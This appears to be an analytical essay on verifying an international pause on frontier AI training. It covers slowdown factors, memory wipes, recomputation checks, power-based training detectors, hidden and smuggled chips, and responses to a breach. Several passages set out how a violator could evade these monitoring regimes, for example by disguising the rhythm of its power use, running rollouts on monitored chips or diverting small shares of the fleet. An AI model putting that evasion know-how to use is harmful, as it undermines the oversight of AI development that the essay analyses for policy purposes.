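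So neither a factor of ten nor a factor of 100 is established. The assessment extrapolates from 20 replicas to thousands and from 72 billion weights to a trillion, and nobody has measured the factor of 100. A useful test would train the same model on the same data with and without a cap, using hundreds of replicas. Until someone runs that test, a cautious estimate should use a factor of ten or less for a cap of 10 MB per second, because a violator might find a better method than the public ones.

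### Rollouts are already inference

The slowdown factors above apply to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the chips generating rollouts need a recent copy of the model and a supply of tasks, but they don't need to exchange gradients. If an owner broke an agreement by running reinforcement learning, much of the fleet might need almost no conversion.

How much this matters depends on the share of the work that goes to rollouts. Developers rarely publish that share, but a rough estimate is possible. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if the developer trains once on every generated token, rollouts account for about a quarter of the FLOP. They take a larger share of the chips' time, because chips reach only about 10% utilisation when generating text, against about 40% when training. On those figures, rollouts would occupy about 57% of the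 chip-hours.

Developers often generate more rollouts than they train on, since the model learns little from many of them. If developers keep one in four, rollouts make up 57% of the FLOP and 84% of the chip-hours in the reinforcement learning part of a run. Their share of the whole run also depends on how much pretraining came before.

Suppose a developer starts with a permitted model and performs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning, of which 80% is rollouts. If 100,000 of the example fleet's H100-equivalents were already in a training network, they could do the remaining 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. The other 900,000 would generate the rollouts in about 51 days at 10% utilisation. The two can overlap, so the whole run might take a little over seven weeks. The developer would need to convert at most a tenth of the fleet, and perhaps none if the research chips had stayed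 in their old networks.

An interconnect limit would still hinder training, because the chips generating rollouts need new versions of the model as it changes. At one byte per weight, sending a trillion-weight model to a rack at 10 MB per second takes 28 hours. Developers now typically update the model that generates the rollouts every few minutes. They can tolerate some delay, particularly when each task takes the model hours, but it is uncertain how much a delay of a day or more would harm a frontier run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether reinforcement learning could produce large gains in capability under such limits.

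For this reason, researchers have proposed further checks on what chips do between receiving a prompt and returning an answer.

### Memory wipes

One proposal is to erase each rack's memory regularly and then let the owner load only approved models. Each wipe would destroy any training progress stored in the rack. To resume secret training, the owner would have to send in all the changes made to the weights since the approved version. For a trillion weights at one byte each, this again takes 28 hours at 10 MB per second. With daily wipes, the rack would be erased before the transfer finished, unless the owner could compress the changes much further.

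Inspectors need proof that the owner has erased the memory. *Memory Wipes*, a report by the engineering company Amodo Design on its first experiments, describes a way to get it. The inspectors send a starting number, from which the owner's machine calculates enough new numbers to fill its memory. They then ask for the contents of random locations and allow too little time for the machine to recalculate them. If the answers are right, the machine must have been storing the numbers, so those locations can't contain anything else.

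The calculation is slow by design. Filling one region of 130 gigabytes would take around 61 hours, because the machine would have to calculate about 2,000 times as many numbers as it finally stored. Amodo Design reduced the time by splitting the memory into pieces and filling them simultaneously. From measurements on a server with H200 GPUs, it estimates that this method could wipe the working memory of a GB200 compute tray, one of the units that make up a rack, in 43 minutes.

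Disks are the main problem for wiping. Amodo Design took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill a single one-terabyte drive, because the drive's write speed fell sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. At that rate, wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would take about 24 hours. This figure is extrapolated rather than measured on a real rack, and writing to all the drives at once might shorten the time. Drives also contain spare storage that the computer can't normally reach, which one reader of the results estimated at about 110 terabytes across a rack. Keeping the disks outside the inference racks would avoid both problems.

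The more often inspectors wipe the machines, the less time customers can use them. A 43-minute wipe would take the machines out of service 3% of the time if done daily and 72% if done hourly, plus the time to reload the model. Wiping the disks as well would take 24 hours, so even a weekly wipe would take the machines out of service 14% of the time. So far Amodo Design has demonstrated the complete procedure only on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, where it erased more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory and an attached drive.

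### Recomputing a sample of outputs

Inspectors could also check that a rack's outputs came from the model the owner declared. A network tap would record everything entering and leaving the rack. The inspectors would pick some of the outputs at random, run the declared model on the inputs that produced them, and compare the results. An owner could still use the chips for other work, but would have trouble getting the results out, because those results wouldn't match the declared model's answers.

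Inspectors can recompute a small random sample of outputs, because even one clear failure would expose a violator. If they recompute one output in 1,000 and an owner sends out 1,000 false outputs, the chance that they miss them all is 37%. With 5,000 false outputs, it is less than 1%. Even if recomputing an output took ten times as much computing as producing it, the checks would use only 1% as much computing as the fleet.

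It is hard to decide what counts as a clear failure. AI chips do many calculations in parallel and round the results, so the same model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt. An owner could blame a suspicious mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes that the owner report enough about each calculation for inspectors to repeat it exactly, so that the check either passes or fails. Another option is to run software that always calculates in the same order. DeepSeek reports minimal loss of performance from this, and the American company Thinking Machines reports a 5% loss.

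*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes an approach that doesn't require perfect matches. Inspectors measure how well a permitted calculation predicts each output. The better the prediction, the less undeclared information the output could contain. Recomputation works like a much tighter interconnect limit. If a rack may send 100 KB per second and permitted inference explains 99% of it, at most 1 KB per second is left for anything else. At that rate, a 27 GB update would take over ten months to leave the rack.

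Owners would worry about exposing their models and their customers' prompts. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, describes a system that would keep all confidential data inside the owner's facility. The tap would give inspectors only hashes, short codes that can be checked against the data later but don't reveal it. When the inspectors challenged a hash, the owner would supply the matching data to a sealed area on site. There, separate machines trusted by each side would repeat the calculation and compare results. The target cost is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

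Nobody has yet built this whole system. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have made prototype taps. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a more secure version that also removes hidden signals from the timing and formatting of network traffic. They expect developing a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

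Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could in principle replace the sealed area by letting the owner prove, without revealing the weights, that the declared model produced an output. In informal tests by the writer who made the tenfold estimate, a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation, even for tiny models. The writer argues that this may still be practical, because an owner who set aside 0.1% of its computing could prove one token in a billion. However, cryptographers told another researcher that each proof would have to cover the whole preceding conversation, which could make it 10,000 times slower still. The writer disagrees, and the amount of computing needed remains unsettled.

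### Accounting for work and bounding each computation

Recomputation checks the outputs that inspectors see, but a rack might also have time for undeclared work. Inspectors could estimate how much computing or memory the declared outputs required and compare that with the rack's capacity. If the declared work used 95% of the capacity, the owner could use at most 5% for anything else. This would severely limit secret rollouts, which need a lot of chip time but little communication.

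Accounting for a chip's arithmetic is difficult because inference leaves so much of its capacity idle. If generating text uses 10% of the chip's peak speed, inspectors can't easily tell whether it spent the rest of its time waiting for memory or doing something else. They could make the owner fill the gap with otherwise useless calculations. To bring the total to 95%, those calculations would have to use 85% of the chip's capacity, which would waste electricity and probably slow the service. Accounting for memory looks easier because operators usually fill most of it with weights and users' conversations. Inspectors would ask for the contents of random locations, as they would after a wipe. Researchers have not yet demonstrated a robust version of either check.

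Even with complete records, inspectors still have to determine whether the declared program is a form of training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests rules that inspectors could test while recomputing samples, such as requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference. But the program might be confusingly written or use a training method that inspectors have never seen.

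*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, by Reuter and colleagues, proposes a test that doesn't require inspectors to recognise training. They would check that an owner can divide all the work into separate pieces that each start from the same fixed model and software, with limits on how much data enters and leaves each piece and how much computation it takes. Reuter and colleagues argue that inference naturally passes this test and that frontier training can't, even with algorithms designed to pass it.

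The size of the gap makes this plausible. One of the paper's authors points out that a prompt of a million tokens is only about 2 megabytes. Reproducing the result of training on a trillion tokens would take about a million times as much data and computation. A developer might try to split the training into small pieces, but each piece would need the current weights and optimiser state, which for a large model come to 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the prompt. Compressing the data or training only some of the weights could reduce this figure, but the reduction would have to be enormous.

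If the argument holds, this check would rule out both low-communication pretraining and frontier-scale reinforcement learning, because both depend on passing new weights from one piece of work to the next. It would also let owners keep their models and software secret. The paper's abstract reports neither a prototype nor a cost. The informal assessment's writer called the proposal promising but had not yet worked out whether it succeeds.

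### How much time stronger checks could add

A researcher who spent about a week reviewing these methods judged that the existing prototypes would hardly slow training at all. In his view, a developer could use the monitored chips for rollouts and do the rest of the training on a small number of chips elsewhere. He thought that stronger checks would probably make this impractical with current algorithms, and that any one of three would be enough:

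- accounting for more than 95% of the chips' computing or memory
- wiping memory every few minutes
- recomputing outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry undeclared information.

Existing tools fell well short of these standards when he wrote. Recomputation prototypes left about 1% of traffic unexplained, 100 times too much, and a wipe took 43 minutes, too long to repeat every few minutes. He later became more optimistic and expected researchers to build prototypes of memory accounting and recomputation within months.

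He estimates that checks this strong could delay a banned training run by at least a year, because developers would need about that long to find training methods that work around them. A year might be enough for governments to develop something better, such as security features built into the chips. But the estimate is a guess about the pace of research, not a measured slowdown factor. It also holds only if developers start the research after the checks are in place. A government that started earlier would shorten its breakout time by however much of that year's work it had already done, and could have a new method ready on the day it decided to break the agreement. Restrictions on research into distributed training would make such preparation harder.

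The author does not expect the year to hold during an intelligence explosion. If AI systems could invent new algorithms quickly, he sees no basic reason why training should need so much communication. Developers might find ways to compress what a model has learned into very small messages, or to train many specialised parts of a model separately and combine them only occasionally. They might also make progress without any large run, by training thousands of small models, each on its own rack, and sharing only the experimental results. He thinks communication limits might still slow AI research greatly, but says nobody knows.

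All these checks, like removable interconnect limits, would do little to delay an open breach, because an owner who expelled the inspectors could disconnect the taps and stop the wipes the same day.

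## Detection, hidden chips and the time needed to respond

A breakout time is long enough only if it exceeds the time other governments need to notice the breach, confirm it, decide on a response and carry it out. Heinonen allowed three to four weeks for inspectors to notice an open Iranian breach and for the IAEA's board to act. The example fleet could convert and finish the banned run in about the same time, 20 to 29 days, if its data centres were already wired for training.

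A violator can trade speed for secrecy. In an open breakout, the owner expels the inspectors and turns the whole fleet to training, so other governments know at once but have little time to respond. In a slow diversion, the owner secretly trains on part of the monitored fleet while the rest goes on serving customers. In a sneak-out, the owner trains on hidden compute, meaning chips that inspectors don't know about or don't monitor. Diversion and sneak-out usually take longer than an open breakout, but other governments may learn of them late or never.

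### What inspectors would see

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately with simple methods, visiting data centres to count the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. These methods would reveal missing racks, new cables or a reopened hall, but not whether a rack was training a model or answering prompts, because it looks the same either way.

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, propose much broader access, which they call whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside staff at the other country's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of every job run on the chips. Most AI companies already keep such records, and inspectors could use AI agents to search them for suspicious activity. Inspection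 could also give earlier warning, because an owner preparing to convert a fleet has to write and test training software, and inspectors reading the code might notice before any chip stopped serving customers.

One objection is that each country would learn the other's trade secrets, but Choussat and Khoja answer that spies can already steal most of them. A harder problem is that a government planning a breach could keep its preparations off the company's systems by having a small team work on separate computers. Inspectors would then have to rely on the physical signs or on someone revealing the plan.

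*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six kinds of checks that could support one another. According to the paper, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical checks, on the chips or in separate devices, could probably be circumvented until researchers solve several open problems.

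Estimates of when those checks will be ready differ. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, judges that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to analyse the results. Alexander gives one to two years in *Introducing Plan A*. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the AI Futures Project itself rates some of the core work as not started or not on track.

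### Power use and workload classifiers

In each step of ordinary training, chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange gradients, and a power meter can detect this cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the readings of a meter on a data centre's main supply, outside the owner's control. Each cycle in the simulation lasts about a second. They used a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes, because the pace of the cycle drifts as chips heat up or a slow chip delays the rest.

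With five minutes of readings, taken at least twice a second, the method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs. It raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings from inference sites. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs.

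In small training experiments, the irregular steps used to hide training also increased the computation needed for an equally good model by 93 to 267%. If the same increase applied to the example fleet, the banned run would take 28 to 53 days instead of 14.5, giving inspectors longer to detect it.

Other detectors measure individual chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used a probe to measure the power going into a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, a classifier could distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chip's own activity counters, which are cheaper to use but easier for the owner to falsify. The table compares the three methods.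 Kimpson and colleagues reported the results for the counters and summarized how Gargiulo's method copes with disguises.

| Detector | What it measures | Tested on | Result without hiding | Result with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site | Simulated data | At least 96% of runs found in five minutes | At least 87% found in a day |
| Gargiulo | Power of one GPU | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Resists many disguises, but not all |
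| *Detecting Hidden ML Training* | The chip's own counters | 152 workloads | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% on the hardest cases |

Even these error rates would produce many mistakes, because inspectors would run the tests so often. A false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute recording means nearly three false alarms a day at every site. The day-long test has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, but inspectors who used it daily at 100 sites would get about 37 false alarms a year. With probes on all 400,000 GPUs in the example fleet, an error rate of 3% would misclassify 12,000 of them in each round. Inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely, not as proof.

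The site-wide test has other limits. Its data are simulated, and any other work with a similar rhythm would trigger it. It searched for cycles between roughly 0.6 and three seconds long, so inspectors might need a wider search for very large runs, whose steps can take ten seconds. It also detects only training in which the chips are synchronized. With low-communication training, thousands of racks might each follow a different rhythm, and these would partly cancel out at the meter. Rollouts are a form of inference, so they would look like ordinary inference.

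Tests on real hardware have so far been small. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also measures an H200, and results from one GPU may not carry over to thousands behind a single meter. Network traffic records may be better evidence of ordinary pretraining, which produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text inference in the July 2026 experiment. A violator who combined low-communication training with irregular steps would be harder to catch with either supply current or traffic records, and no published test has tried that combination.

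### From an alarm to a decision

Instruments could raise an alarm within minutes or days, but confirming a breach could take much longer because inspectors would have to visit the site, question staff and hear the owner's explanation. An agreement could shorten the process by treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that there is a precedent in nuclear inspections for presuming that an uncooperative state has something to hide.

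Governments have usually taken years to respond to suspected breaches of arms-control agreements. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board formally found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the exposure. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking a treaty on medium-range missiles, and it left the treaty in 2019. The fastest well-known response was Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in September 2007, within months of obtaining photographs from inside the building. The IAEA concluded only in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

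A government that believed it had two weeks might act faster than governments did in the Iranian and Russian cases, where diplomats had reason to think they could wait. But an AI dispute would add another delay, because officials would have to agree that the new model was dangerous as well as prohibited. In several of Plan A's failure scenarios, the monitoring works but the people in charge persuade themselves not to act on what it finds.

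### Slow diversion

If the owner of the example fleet diverted a tenth of it, 100,000 H100-equivalents, the banned run would take 145 days. The owner would presumably start just after a check, so other governments' warning time would depend on how often inspectors checked. The table gives the time left in the run if the first check finds the diversion, and the chance that inspectors find it before the run ends if each check has only a 50% chance of detecting it.

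| Interval between checks | Time left if the first check succeeds | Chance of discovery at 50% per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 138 days | over 99.9% |
| 1 month | 115 days | 94% |
| 3 months | 54 days | 50% |
| 6 months | none | none |

If governments needed two months to confirm the breach and respond, inspectors would have to check at least every 85 days, and more often if they sometimes missed a breach. The IAEA uses similar reasoning when it checks highly enriched uranium more often than natural uranium. Continuous power and network monitoring could detect a diversion within days.

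The owner could also divert only 5% of the fleet. The run would then take 290 days, and customers would be unlikely to notice the loss of one chip in 20. The site-wide power test might not detect the run either. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the hidden run had 90% of the power allotted to AI work at the site, so their results are of little use for judging whether the test would catch an owner who diverts a small share of the chips at every site.

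An owner who diverted a small share of the chips at every site would still have to send updates between buildings over links that inspectors could monitor. Putting the whole run in one building would reduce traffic between sites, but training would then dominate that building's power use. A site-wide power meter and a network monitor therefore complement each other.

### How many chips could stay hidden

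None of this monitoring covers chips that inspectors don't know about. *Introducing Plan A* explains that most existing chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and that the two governments would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 98.5% covers both groups. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with each country's declarations, then checking satellite images and electricity use. An H100 and its cooling draw very roughly 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, so 50,000 of them would need 50 to 75 megawatts. Hiding that much power use is difficult, but 1,000 chips would use no more power than a large office building.

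*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a member of the project, gives a colleague's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese programme could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. The author thinks an American programme could probably divert a similar share. He estimates an overall risk of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force a response. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

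Smuggling is a reason to doubt that inspectors could trace chips through sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and through shipments via Southeast Asia.

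An inspector who can enter Chinese data centres might still find smuggled chips, and China might declare them under an agreement that let it keep them. But the smuggling shows that a chip's recorded buyer may not be its user. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) reports that American officials hid location trackers in the packaging of some AI servers, though only in selected shipments already under investigation.

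Public information would help little in finding hidden chips. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered only 10 to 20% of the world's GPU clusters by computing power in early 2025, and about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Intelligence agencies know more, but their past estimates of covert assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15%, according to Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*. Clymer expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but thinks it would be hard to know whether China had moved 5% of its compute to secret data centres. If China has 5 million H100-equivalents, 5% would be 250,000, enough to finish the banned run in 58 days.

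### What a hidden share means in time

The number of chips in a hidden share depends on the total, so the table applies the same shares to the example fleet and to 35 million H100-equivalents, roughly the world's operating stock at the end of 2026. The table assumes 40% utilisation and a violator who can use all the hidden chips together. The 0.1% share is an optimistic case in which inspectors find almost all the chips.

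| Share hidden | Chips, from the example fleet | Running time | Chips, from the world's stock | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 290 days | 1.75 million | 8 days |
| 1.5% | 15,000 | 2.6 years | 525,000 | 4 weeks |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 8 years | 175,000 | 12 weeks |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 40 years | 35,000 | 14 months |

The owner of the example fleet would take a long time to complete the banned run using a hidden 1.5% of its chips, but a state that controlled 1.5% of the world's chips would need four weeks.

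The AI Futures Project's estimate is longer, at more than a decade for a secret project with the missing 1.5%, mostly because it uses a different endpoint. The table covers one run the size of Grok 4's, while the estimate covers the time a state would need to reach a decisive advantage, which would take years of research and much larger runs. A member of the AI Futures Project has explained that compute drives most of that research and that a secret project would have far less compute than the legal ones. The estimate therefore also depends on how fast algorithms improve and how many of them a secret project can copy.

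Plan A's openness makes copying easier. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that secret projects could use about 38% of the progress made under the deal if companies published all their training code and algorithms. The share would fall to 24% if auditors passed on only selected information, and to 7% under almost complete secrecy. The author still prefers openness despite the leaks, because it would let outside researchers check whether companies were developing AI safely.

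Inspectors must also find a larger share of the chips as the stock grows. If any secret project with more than 35,000 H100-equivalents is dangerous, they can miss no more than 0.1% of the chips today, and no more than about 0.04% in a year's time if the stock grows 2.6-fold.

### When slowing the monitored fleet stops helping

Once some chips are hidden, a tighter interconnect limit has diminishing returns. If a fraction h of the fleet is hidden and runs at full speed, and a limit slows the rest by a factor S, then the run takes:

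running time = 14.5 days / (h + (1 − h) / S)

The table gives the result for the example fleet if the violator can combine the two groups perfectly.

| Slowdown factor | 5% hidden | 1.5% hidden | 0.1% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 days | 128 days | 144 days |
| 25 | 165 days | 267 days | 354 days |
| 100 | 244 days | 1.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 1,000 | 285 days | 2.5 years | 20 years |
| No training on monitored chips | 290 days | 2.6 years | 40 years |

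With 5% of chips hidden, raising the slowdown factor from 100 to 1,000 adds only 41 days, because the hidden chips already supply most of the computing power. With 0.1% hidden, the same change adds about 16 years. The hidden chips and the slowed chips contribute equally when the slowdown factor is about 19 for a hidden share of 5%, 66 for 1.5% and 1,000 for 0.1%. At higher slowdown factors, inspectors would gain more from finding hidden chips than from tightening the limit.

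Reinforcement learning could make a small hidden share of chips much more useful, because the violator could generate rollouts on monitored chips, as Clymer suggests, and use the hidden 5% only to update the model. If rollouts make up 80% of the banned run's FLOP, the 50,000 hidden chips need to perform only 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 58 days instead of 290. The other 950,000 chips could generate the rollouts in about seven weeks at 10% utilisation. Traffic limits and recomputation checks on the monitored chips would obstruct this, so they also limit what a violator can do with hidden chips.

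### MIRI's case against a network of small sites

A violator might also spread its hidden chips over many small sites. MIRI's draft agreement applied its limit of 16 H100-equivalents to each cluster, and counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place or joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second. It also counted chips that worked together over slower links, but the owner of a small site could deny that the site belonged to such a network.

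MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a memory limit meant to close this gap. A member of the team added it after reviewing research on distributed training and simulating such networks. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that a secret run at frontier scale would then cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.

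The H20 shows why memory matters. Because its arithmetic is slow, the old limit would have let an owner put 107 of them, with a total of about 10 terabytes of memory, in one unregistered site. The new limit allows 13. At 16 bytes per weight, each site could train a complete copy of a model with at most 80 billion weights, slightly larger than Covenant-72B. To train a larger model, the violator would have to split each copy across several sites and send activations between them over ordinary internet links.

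MIRI argues that other governments would probably find such a network in any case. They would already have located most chips when the agreement began, leaving few for the violator to collect. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and the agreement would reward and protect anyone who reported the network. The United States and China could also inspect suspicious sites at short notice, and finding one site might lead them to the rest.

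The argument about technicians is persuasive. If 500 people knew enough to report the network and each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be more than 99%. But the argument is strongest for a network run by a company or a criminal group. A government could put 40,000 H100s in one military facility with a few dozen carefully chosen staff, and a limit on small sites would not affect it. Finding that facility would depend on the initial count of chips, intelligence work and signs such as power use. The simulation behind the new limit extrapolates beyond the size of any distributed run so far, so the estimated cost and number of sites could change.

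### Responding to a breach

**Cutting off chips and cloud services.** Choussat and Khoja argue that either the United States or China could slow the other's AI development by restricting exports or sabotaging key suppliers, because so few companies can make advanced chips. Export controls are easy to reverse if a suspected violation proves not to have happened, but they would not slow an open breakout on chips the violator already has. Ending access to cloud services could work within a day, but only against a violator that rents chips in a country willing to cut it off.

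A supply cutoff would be more effective against a small secret project, because a run on 1,000 chips would take 40 years and most of the hardware would fail before it finished. But the other chipmaking countries would have to cooperate, and Friedman criticises Plan A for treating Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as minor complications. Each has its own interests and would expect something in return.

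The other side could match the breach by starting its own training run, so that the violator gained no lasting lead. The United States could do this especially quickly, since it has about seven times as many chips as China. If a government knows its rival can catch up in days, it has less reason to cheat. However, both countries would then be training the kind of model they had agreed was too dangerous. Matching might preserve the balance of power, but it would double the risk if the main danger is that people lose control of the AI.

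**Placing new data centres within the rival's reach.** Under Plan A, the United States would build new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build them in Canada. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that the United States could not defend a site in Mongolia against China but could destroy the equipment as it left, so China would gain nothing by seizing the site. The author fears that if the sites were further from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, one might manage to keep its chips, or both might decide that destroying the chips was too much trouble.

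Friedman objects that Mongolia and Canada are sovereign countries, not convenient pieces of land. He also thinks exposed data centres would make a crisis more dangerous. A country that hides or protects some of its nuclear weapons can still retaliate after an attack, but a data centre that its rival can easily destroy gives it a reason to act first. A false alarm from a workload classifier could then lead a government to destroy equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

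**Sabotage and force.** A government with only days to respond could try to stop the run directly. Choussat and Khoja mention cyberattacks that corrupt the training data or damage the GPUs, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. Some strategists would deter countries from seeking AI dominance mainly by threatening such attacks, backed by missile strikes on data centres. Sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, but a developer with saved copies of the weights could often repair the damage and resume.

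Bombing could stop a run within hours if the attacker knew where the chips were. It could also start a war between nuclear powers, so a threat to bomb American or Chinese data centres might not be credible. The attack would have to come before the run ended, because the owner could copy the finished weights to another site in minutes or hours. The strikes on Iran in June 2025 also caused inspectors to lose track of the country's enriched uranium. A strike on declared data centres could likewise end inspections and leave other governments knowing less about any hidden chips.
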